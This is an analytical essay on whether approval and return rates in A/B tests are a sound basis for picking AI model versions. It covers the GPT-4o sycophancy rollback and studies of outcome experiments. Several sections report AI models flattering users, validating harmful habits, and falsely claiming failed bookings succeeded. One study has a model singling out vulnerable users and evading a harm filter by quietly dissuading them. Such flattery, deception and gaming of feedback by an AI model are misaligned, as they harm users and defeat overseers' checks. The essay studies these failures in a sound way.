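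The faulty experiment is strong evidence against counting queries, but it does not show that counting sessions would have caught the fault, because Kohavi and colleagues do not report how sessions per user changed. They acknowledge assuming that a better experience brings more users over time, which a controlled experiment cannot test. Counting sessions can also mislead, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later counts as two sessions. The team would have preferred to count completed tasks per user, but had no good way to identify a task.

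Bing's launch metric weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu. The chapter treats a change that dramatically raised revenue as a success because the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

Sessions per user also has a statistical drawback, which is that running a test longer does little to make the estimate more precise. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to the ratio of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to the square root of the number of users. In most experiments, the interval narrows as a longer run brings in more users. For sessions per user, the coefficient of variation grows nearly as fast as the square root of the number of users, because the gap between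 frequent and occasional users widens over time. At Bing, the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. Teams that want a more precise estimate have to put more users into the test each day, which is easier for an assistant with many users.

The search argument applies best when people use an assistant like a search engine, to get an answer and leave. A language learner who talks to an assistant for an hour may be getting what she wants, so a long session would not be a bad sign in her case.

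### Google's long-run advertising experiments

Google's search advertising team measured whether a version changed people's habits. Showing more ads earns more money in the short term, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated this slow learning from the immediate effect of the ads shown.

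For about three months, one group of browsers got the changed version and another got the usual one. Then both groups got the same version, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked on ads had to come from what they had experienced earlier. The weakness of this design is that it gives no results until the three months are over.

The team therefore also showed the changed version to another group, which they picked afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual version. On any day, they could compare people who had seen the change for weeks with people seeing it for the first time. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, higher or lower depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing.

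Acting on the results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for the user experience and for the business. The conference paper behind their post, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the change in people's clicking to the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages those ads led to.

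Google's ad experiment is probably the best evidence for judging versions by approval and return. Google measured only users' behavior, but did so for long enough to conclude that it should show them fewer ads. However, the behavior it measured was willingness to click on ads, in which it has an obvious interest. The result was good for users because annoying them lost Google money. If a habit were profitable for a developer but bad for its users, the same kind of experiment would support encouraging it.

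### Two search deployments in 2026

Two published tests of newer search systems, which use language models, compared users' behavior with human judges' separate assessments of quality. In both, users searched again less often with the version the judges preferred.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SERM*, built a model for a social platform that scores how well each document fits a query. Clicks and reading time helped them find cases that the old model had probably misjudged, and other language models then supplied new labels. Human annotators who compared the results side by side preferred the new system. In an A/B test with about 70 million users in each arm, the results were as follows:

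| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback from users | −1.2081% | 0.0001 |
| Searches that users had to rephrase | −0.0839% | 0.0023 |
| The same, for rare queries | −0.1312% | 0.0015 |
| Retention over 14 days | +0.0359% | 0.0278 |

All four measures moved in the direction that the defenders would predict, but the retention result is the least secure. Its p-value of 0.0278 is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single measure, but a common correction for testing four measures lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which only the other three results meet. The retention gain is also tiny, though Wang and colleagues convert it to 25,130 user-days across the whole arm and point out that gains of 0.01% count as significant on a platform of this size. A small effect on retention is unsurprising, because better ranking of search results is only one of many reasons to open a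 social app.

RedNote's AI search is closer to an assistant, because it writes an answer instead of listing documents. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* reports that experts preferred the new model's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries. In the A/B test, the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which they immediately rephrased their query fell by 2.81%. The developers report no retention figure.

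A fall in re-search can mislead in the same way as queries per session at Bing, because people also stop searching when a wrong answer convinces them. In one of RedNote's own examples, a user asked why a succulent's leaves had growths like tumors. The old model named a plausible disease, anthracnose, but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics. Anthracnose is fungal, so antibiotics would not have worked. A user who didn't know this would have read the answer for more than five seconds and had no reason to search again, so the answer would have counted as a success on both measures.

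RedNote's developers have people audit a sample of live answers for serious faults every day, rather than relying on users to find such errors. When they built the scoring system used in training, one group of annotators saw only the question and the answer, as a user would, while another group also saw the system's reasoning and the cited evidence. The second group was meant to catch subtle factual errors in answers that read well, so the developers evidently expected ordinary readers to miss some of them.

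### When users can tell whether they were helped

Bing's users could see that the search results were poor, and people who clicked on a bad ad landed on a bad page. Approval and return are evidence of benefit when users can tell, as these people could, whether they were helped. For that, a user has to find out how things went and connect the outcome with the assistant's answer. In an A/B test, she has to do both before the test ends.

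A failed code fix meets these conditions easily. A programmer pastes in a function that crashes, runs the assistant's correction, and sees it crash again. She knows within a minute that the correction failed, and she can blame the assistant because she changed nothing else. After the third failure, she opens a competitor's tool. If a new version fails this way more often than the old one, a week of data from enough programmers will probably show it. But she notices only the faults that appear when she runs the code.

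Approval and return rates are unlikely to reveal poor career advice. Suppose a user describes two job offers, and the assistant recommends the start-up in a warm, well-organized answer. She gives it a thumbs-up and comes back the next day for help with her resignation letter, so the A/B test records her as a satisfied user who returned. Fourteen months later, more than a year after the test ended, the start-up lets her go. She cannot know how the other job would have turned out, and her manager and the economy also played a part. She may even have used the assistant more while she worked there, because a bad job gave her more to ask about.

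More experience with an assistant would not help a user much in judging its advice. Suppose that 650 of every 1,000 people who get careful advice are content with their choice a year later, compared with 600 of every 1,000 who get careless advice. The careless version has left 50 more people discontented, and none of them can tell whether better advice would have changed anything. Economists call services like this credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. Car repair and much of medicine are standard examples, where customers rely on licenses and second opinions as well as their own impressions.

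Defenders can correctly answer that the developer, like the user, doesn't know how the other job would have gone. That is a good reason for the developer not to push its own view of her career on her. But her thumbs-up is still very weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

The condition therefore holds for only some uses of an assistant, but a launch metric usually averages over all of them. If users can check the answers themselves in nine out of ten conversations, a version that writes better code but gives worse career advice will probably win its A/B test.

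## The case that these scores select for pleasing and retaining users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT that had done well in its A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Critics of using approval and return rates to choose versions think this was more than one company's mistake. A developer that keeps choosing the versions people like and return to will accumulate whatever traits have that effect, which can include flattery as well as helpfulness.

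### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI builds each major update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

One of these changes was the additional reward based on thumbs ratings. In reinforcement learning, the total reward comes from several sources, so adding one reduces the relative influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

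When OpenAI then reviewed the update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers on the staff said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process at the time had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

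The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

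OpenAI's first statement was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer post on May 2, it said the launch was the wrong decision and admitted that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem. A bigger test of the same kind would not have helped, because more users would just have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version.

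### The version called HH

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which describes how the company picked the April version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

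HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because its replies kept conversations going and validated users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote in its post that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if staff had already identified the fault, the problem was more that OpenAI gave their warning little weight than that it lacked a measurement.

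The version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the version already in use, so if that version flatters people, a candidate that flatters them equally will show no difference. Flattery can therefore build up over several releases without any one test showing a large change.

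HH is the clearest public example of an assistant that won on user approval and return rates but that its developer withdrew over a serious fault. How much the A/B test contributed to that fault is less clear. Teams at OpenAI concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, so HH was probably sycophantic before any user was assigned to it. The test could have helped OpenAI reject HH, but it favored HH. Neither account describes the other finalists, and if they were all trained with the same reward for thumbs ratings, choosing another one might have made little difference.

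The complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are not a random sample either. The average user may well have kept liking HH. The objection to HH is that telling someone his bad business plan has potential serves him poorly, even if he enjoys hearing it.

### Local user preference optimization

GPT-4o's developers had been training on users' choices well before April 2025. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces the model's popularity to side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the reporters that staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces this account.

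The method used users' choices between two answers, while the April update added ratings of single answers. One person who worked on the model said the method taught a model to copy users' preferences in the comparisons, then used that model to maximize the score.

According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI then entered an anonymous version on LMArena, and it did far better than expected. One of them called the gain in daily active users a "wow" bump, not just a statistically significant one. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

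These results fit the critics' argument, because preference and use rose without a similar rise in measured ability. They don't prove that flattery caused the whole gain. GPT-4o may have become clearer, more concise or better at drafting emails, and tests of science and reasoning would not measure those improvements. The account also comes from unnamed people recalling internal results, and OpenAI has not published the figures.

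### What OpenAI changed, and what happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI responded by measuring sycophancy directly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded the model's replies to conversations resembling real use and made the grade part of the training reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests included one of the signals OpenAI had lacked in April, but that signal still didn't measure what happened to users after they read the replies.

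Some people liked GPT-5 less for this reason. When OpenAI launched it and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users complained about the new model's colder tone, and Altman restored the old one for paying subscribers. One user told him that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of its success. That fairly states the revealed-preference view, and critics can't dismiss it by pointing out that the model was agreeable, because this user knew that and wanted it.

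Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Some doctors think that constant agreement can trigger or worsen such crises in vulnerable people, while OpenAI and others say the causal role of chatbots is not yet settled. The cases can't show whether ChatGPT contributed, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway.

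In October 2025, OpenAI extended its tests again. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that baseline tests for all future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, in addition to suicide and self-harm, which the company had long tested for.

The company was also worried about growth. In the same month, Nick Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees told the Times that his message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, but gives no figure. Its writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.

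Early in December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told employees to concentrate on ChatGPT. According to Low's copy of the Journal article, Altman put improving the model first in his memo, through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of LMArena as an example of the goal. The reporters write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. The company told them it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful and balances them with expert review and testing. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI still wanted to train on users' approval, but it doesn't show how much weight the company gave those signals.

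OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share is a poor measure of how many people would have preferred it, since only paying subscribers could choose it and they had to switch from the default. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their own customized assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still build on it. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so their approval continued to influence ChatGPT after GPT-4o was removed.

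### Choosing versions as a form of optimization

OpenAI could stop using thumbs ratings in training and still have part of the problem. Suppose a developer never trains on user signals and changes its model and system prompt for unrelated reasons, such as fixing bugs or adding features. Almost any change to a language model also alters other behavior. One update might make the assistant slightly quicker to agree, and another might make it end more answers with a question. If the developer releases only the updates that raise retention, it will also select for side effects that keep people coming back.

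Keeping only the updates that pass an A/B test resembles biological evolution, in which selection acts on random mutations. It also resembles the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which each reply gets a reward of one or zero and the model learns only from the replies that got a one. Nobody has to intend the result. For example, an engineer might shorten the system prompt to save money and never learn that the new wording also made the assistant less willing to admit ignorance.

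Even if this argument is right, the pressure from each test is small. A decision to release or reject a version carries one bit of information, and choosing one of eight candidates carries three, far less than training supplies. A/B tests alone have therefore probably not done much to shape the character of today's assistants. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, since training played the main part in it. The pressure grows if a developer tests more candidates, tests them more often or generates them automatically.

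### A worked illustration

The harm or benefit from selection depends on how the candidates differ. In this invented model, each version has a return score R, which is the sum of how much it helps people (h) and how much it merely pleases them (p). Pleasing raises the score but costs users something, at a rate c:

R = h + p

B = h − cp

Here B is the benefit to users. Assume that h and p vary independently between versions, each with a normal distribution around zero and with standard deviations σh and σp. The developer tests k versions and releases the one with the highest R. Compared with releasing one at random, the expected change in benefit is:

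m(σh² − cσp²) / √(σh² + σp²)

The number m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 when k is 8. The formula follows because R has a standard deviation of √(σh² + σp²), which makes the winner's expected score m times that. Helping and pleasing contribute to this score in proportion to their variances, σh² and σp².

With eight versions, σh = 1 and c = 0.5, the winner's expected values are:

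| | σp = 1 | σp = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return score, R | +2.01 | +3.18 |
| Helping, h | +1.01 | +0.64 |
| Pleasing, p | +1.01 | +2.55 |
| Benefit to users, B | +0.50 | −0.64 |

Choosing the A/B test's winner benefits users when the versions differ as much in helping as in pleasing, even though half of the winner's score comes from pleasing users. But it harms them when the versions differ twice as much in pleasing as in helping. The developer sees only the top row, where the harmful choice looks more successful than the beneficial one.

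The break-even point is where σp² equals σh²/c, which here is a σp of about 1.41. Testing more versions increases m, which makes a gain or loss larger but doesn't move the break-even point. Random noise in the measured score shrinks both gains and losses towards zero.

The model assumes that the return score counts helping and pleasing equally, that pleasing always harms users, and that the harm rises in proportion to the pleasing. Warmth may help a frightened patient follow good advice, which would make c negative for her. Helping and pleasing may also be correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink the loss in the right-hand column from 0.64 to 0.27. All the numbers are invented, and nobody has published estimates of σh, σp or c for a real assistant.

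The Times account nevertheless suggests a reason to worry about σp. OpenAI first kept the candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then ran the A/B test on those. This screen presumably raised the quality of all the finalists, but it also made them more alike in how much they helped people, so more of the remaining difference lay in how much they pleased people. If the screen halved σh to 0.5 and left σp at 1, the winner of the A/B test would on average be 0.32 worse for users than a finalist picked at random.

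### Training on simulated users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published a laboratory study of the problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the rated conversations, repeating this until simulated satisfaction stopped rising.

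The conversations fell into four groups, and in each one a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
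- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers also tried making only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. This model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training.

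In an A/B test, harm to one in fifty users will barely change the average over all users, and because the harmed users rate the harmful replies highly, that small change will look like an improvement.

No real people took part in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who call their setup with undecided users unrealistic. They argue that their results would hold even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human annotators made models better at misleading those annotators. The largest model Williams and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their results are best read as evidence that training on user feedback can produce harmful replies, not as an estimate of how often it does.

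Later evidence from real products confirms part of the picture. Examples include OpenAI's experience with thumbs data in April 2025 and Meta's thumbs-up classifier, which scored flattering farewells highly. Neither company reported a model that had learned to single out vulnerable users, but both relied mainly on averages, which are a poor way to detect such a model.

### Whether added evaluations can veto a bad winner

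A developer can address all this and still score versions on user approval and return. It can use the A/B test to pick the most popular candidate, test separately for sycophancy and other known faults, and refuse to release a version that fails. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches in this way.

This is a strong answer. In the worked illustration, if a veto left eight eligible versions and cut σp among them from 2 to 1, the expected loss of 0.64 would become a gain of 0.50. OpenAI made sycophancy much rarer in GPT-5 and released the model although some users found it cold, which is evidence that a developer can do something similar in practice. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, an essay on the HH episode from a data scientist's point of view, argues that a developer interested only in engagement would not have withdrawn HH.

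But a veto covers only the faults that someone has thought to test for. The August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5 came after the new sycophancy measures. OpenAI later wrote tests for other kinds of conversation, and in automated grading this version behaved as desired in 50% of difficult cases involving emotional reliance and 27% of those involving mental health. The October 3 version reached 97% and 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* confirms that these were the versions compared.

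These scores greatly exaggerate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to produce bad answers. The improvement may also be partly due to training the new version on the same definitions that the graders used. Still, OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies in real use fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, so the August version had faults worth fixing that its release tests had missed.

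Suppose that σp is 2 in the worked illustration and that half of the variance in pleasing comes from habits the developer tests for and half from habits it doesn't. A perfect veto on the tested habits would reduce σp² from 4 to 2. With the remaining variance, all from untested habits, the A/B test would produce no expected change in benefit to users.

Rare harms are hard to test for even when the developer knows about them. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about three in a random sample of 10,000. OpenAI therefore relies largely on prepared cases, which may lack the details that prompt a bad reply in real use. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also disagreed, reaching the same verdict only 71–77% of the time.

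Williams and colleagues tried something like a veto by having a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data before each round. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model began deceiving users in a different way. Instead of claiming that bookings had succeeded, it talked users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge model was worse at recognizing this as harmful, and users would probably find it harder to notice too.

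A release veto is less likely to have this effect, because it applies to only a few finished versions, which leaves little opportunity for training to exploit gaps in the test. The difference shrinks if engineers retrain a rejected version until it passes or use the test's score as a reward, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. A better safeguard is to keep some tests out of training altogether and to check real conversations for faults that no test covers, especially conversations with the users who most approve of the new version.

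A veto also has to hold when the people who want to release the product disagree with it. Rejecting a version means losing everything good about it, which is why OpenAI went back only as far as GG. Sometimes a warning leads to no decision at all. In an extract from their article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and the company adopted it only months later, after reports of severe harm. A numerical limit set before the test would be harder to dismiss than a tester's sense that something is off, but the developer would have to know in advance what to measure.

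## The case for measuring users' later outcomes on the same platforms

A developer that wants to set a limit on harm before a test begins has to measure how its users fare afterwards. Supporters of outcome experiments point out that developers already assign large numbers of real users to different versions at random, which outsiders can't do. The missing step is to find out, months later, what happened to the people in each arm.

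Because users were assigned at random, researchers can still compare the two arms months after a test. The difference between them may be small, though, if the developer moved everyone to the same version after a week. This is less of a problem for decisions that people make once. A woman who accepts a job during the week of the test may still be in that job a year later, after the developer has retired both versions.

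### Votes after a message on Facebook

Facebook linked random assignment to a later outcome as early as November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how the site divided about 61 million adult users who visited that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a "social" message at the top of their feed, with a reminder to vote, a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,044 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

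The researchers measured the outcome outside Facebook, by matching 6.3 million users to American states' public records of who voted. These records don't show how people voted. The researchers matched users in groups, and *Yahtzee*, a paper on the procedure, explains that this kept individual users anonymous.

Adding pictures of friends to the message raised the share of people who pressed "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%, a gain of 2.08 percentage points. Actual turnout rose by only 0.39 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.33 points. Clicks were even more misleading for the message without pictures. Nearly 18% of the people who saw it pressed the button, but their turnout was the same as that of people who saw no message, give or take about half a point.

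Bond and colleagues also found that the message affected people who hadn't received it. They estimate that it brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends. Such spillover can make two arms look more alike than they should, because some people in the control arm have friends in the test arm. Spillover would probably matter less for private career advice than for a message designed to spread.

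Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15.1 million users in 13 states to voting records by name, state and date of birth. Facebook tested two treatments this time, a banner above the feed and stories within it about friends who had voted. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both and 73.91% among people assigned to neither. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The interval is wide for a sample this large because Facebook assigned only 1% of users to neither treatment.

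The 2012 experiment nearly went wrong in a way that a test of assistants also could. Some people assigned to the banner also got a phone notification, which led some of them to open Facebook when they otherwise would not have. As a result, the arms differed in age among people who logged in that day. Jones and colleagues therefore analyzed everyone they had matched, including people who never opened the site on election day.

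### Job moves after contact suggestions on LinkedIn

LinkedIn suggests contacts to its members through a feature called People You May Know, and it routinely tests changes to the feature's algorithm. Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT later analyzed tests from 2015 and 2019, which had covered more than 20 million people, to learn which kinds of contacts helped people get jobs. Some variants had suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones, so the tests had randomly changed what kinds of contacts people made.

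The researchers took the outcome from members' own profiles. They counted a job move if a member reported joining a company at least a year after a contact had reported working there, provided the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. Closer contacts correlated with more job moves, but the result reversed when the researchers used only differences produced by the random assignment, and moderately distant contacts helped most. A new contact was most useful when the two people shared about ten contacts, and less useful when they shared fewer or more.

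The LinkedIn study is probably the best precedent for following up people who ask an assistant about a job. LinkedIn had already run the tests, so the researchers only had to define an outcome and wait to measure it. When they compared industries using the 2019 tests, too little time had passed to study job moves, so they instead counted job applications in the three months after the experiment.

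Profiles are a weaker source than voting records. If a variant made people more active on LinkedIn, they might also update their profiles sooner, and the researchers would then see more job moves in that arm even if both arms had changed jobs equally often. This is less likely because the variants barely changed how much people posted, commented or sent messages. A profile also doesn't show whether the new job was any good.

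### Surveys during the 2020 election

No public record shows how people feel or what they believe, so researchers have to ask them. Meta and a group of academics did this on a large scale around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram in the two experiments reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 for staying off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying off for one week, so that both groups had a similar experience and were about equally likely to remain in the study.

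The researchers surveyed participants before the deactivation, just after the election and again in December. They also matched participants to state voting records and public campaign donation records. Staying off either platform reduced political participation, mostly online. The effects on turnout and political polarization were close to zero.

Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report how the same experiments affected people's moods. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who left for one week. For Instagram, the gain was 0.041. The Facebook effect would move an average person past only about 2% of the others, but an ordinary A/B test would have missed this improvement and recorded a sharp drop in engagement.

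A second experiment is closer to a test of versions, because people kept using Facebook with a different ranking of posts. The treatment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed for three months. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable change in eight political attitudes and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. All 23,377 participants answered at least one survey after the election, so the result does not cover people who dropped out before then.

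A third experiment showed people the newest posts first instead of using the platforms' usual ranking. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, people spent substantially less time on both platforms. Political attitudes did not change, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast episode with one of the researchers. A company could not have inferred the effect on political attitudes from the change in time spent.

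The main weakness of these studies is that their participants selected themselves. For the Facebook deactivation experiment, Meta invited 10.6 million users. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 52,821 agreed to take part and to deactivate, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis, fewer than one in 500 of those invited. Although random assignment makes the two arms comparable, the volunteers may still differ from typical Facebook users. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to correct for some of the differences. A study of assistants might lose fewer people, because agreeing to a survey is a smaller request than giving up Facebook for six weeks.

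### From a scheduled visit to a good home

The property-search test in *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* shows how much a company can learn from its own logs. QuintoAndar, a housing marketplace in Latin America, split its assistant's users evenly between two ways of ranking recommended homes. The control arm kept the existing search ranking. In the test arm, a language model scored each home against the user's request, and the assistant showed the five highest-scoring homes. The test did not vary the model that talked to users.

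Clicks on the recommended homes rose by 5.3%, and scheduled visits rose by 4.8%. If both arms saw about the same number of listings, the extra clicks led to visits about as often as the usual ones did, so people probably weren't just clicking on prettier listings.

For a visit to lead to a good purchase, the user still has to turn up, like the home, agree on a price, sign a contract, and remain content after a winter there. More visits can be a bad sign. Someone who signs after seeing three flats is probably better off than someone who has to see eight, just as Bing users searched more when the results were poor. To find out whether more visits meant better outcomes, QuintoAndar would need to compare how many people in each arm signed a contract, then ask them a year later whether they would choose the same home again. The company handles housing transactions digitally, so it may already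 have the contract numbers.

### Experiments on learning

Learning is one of the easier later outcomes to measure, because teachers already set exams. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform for schools, tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message the model drafted and revised it where necessary. Pupils who used the AI tutor did at least as well on every learning outcome as those who chatted with human tutors. The result is encouraging for supervised AI tutoring, but Google can't use it to choose between two versions of LearnLM.

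*StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to that because it compares several AI tutors by how much people learn from them. Its 2,383 participants practiced questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Gains with AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, and one AI tutor achieved this at roughly a nine-hundredth of the cost of human tutoring. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages, and more messages with more correct practice answers and larger gains. Defenders of engagement could fairly cite this as a case where more use and more learning go together, although the finding is a correlation.

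*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 7,200 students took part over three semesters and their teachers designed AI tools for their own courses. The students learned more, as measured by supervised in-person exams, but their activity in the course and their ratings of it did not change. If the universities had judged the tools only by activity and ratings, they would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

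The exams matter because a student using an assistant can hand in good work without learning anything. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, therefore includes only randomized studies that tested students without AI help. One of them compared Iris, a tutor that guides students through a problem, with unrestricted ChatGPT in a 90-minute exercise for 452 programming students at the Technical University of Munich. This resembles a test of two versions of an assistant, because Iris and ChatGPT handle the same request differently.

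None of these studies measured health or work, and none assigned an assistant's general users to different versions and measured what later happened to them. Developers may have run such an experiment without publishing the results. The experiments on learning show that researchers can compare AI tools by a later outcome when the users share a goal and someone is already testing them, but people who ask ChatGPT about a job offer aren't tested on it afterwards.

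### Following up a job offer

A developer could run an outcome experiment to test whether people with a job offer fare better with its current assistant or with a candidate version that asks more questions before giving advice.

The developer first invites a random sample of users to join a study, while they all still have the same version. It tells them that they may receive different versions and that researchers will contact them months later. Those who agree give an email address and a phone number, and answer a few questions about their present job and how satisfied they are with it. Allcott and colleagues also obtained consent and ran a first survey before assignment. Because users agree before they are assigned a version, neither version can influence who agrees to take part. The answers about the present job can also make the final estimate more precise, as data on past voting did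 in 2012.

The second step is to find the participants who have a job offer to decide on. A classifier reads each participant's messages for an offer she has not yet accepted or refused. When it finds the first one, the system assigns her to an arm, and that arm's version of the assistant writes the reply. If the developer instead searched finished conversations for job offers, the candidate version's extra questions would bring up offers that people using the current version never mentioned. The two arms would then contain different kinds of people, as they did among the people who logged in to Facebook in 2012.

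She then stays in the same arm of the test for six months, because she may come back for help negotiating the salary or writing a resignation letter, or to complain about her new manager. The developer has to keep both versions running for that long and apply any urgent safety fix to both.

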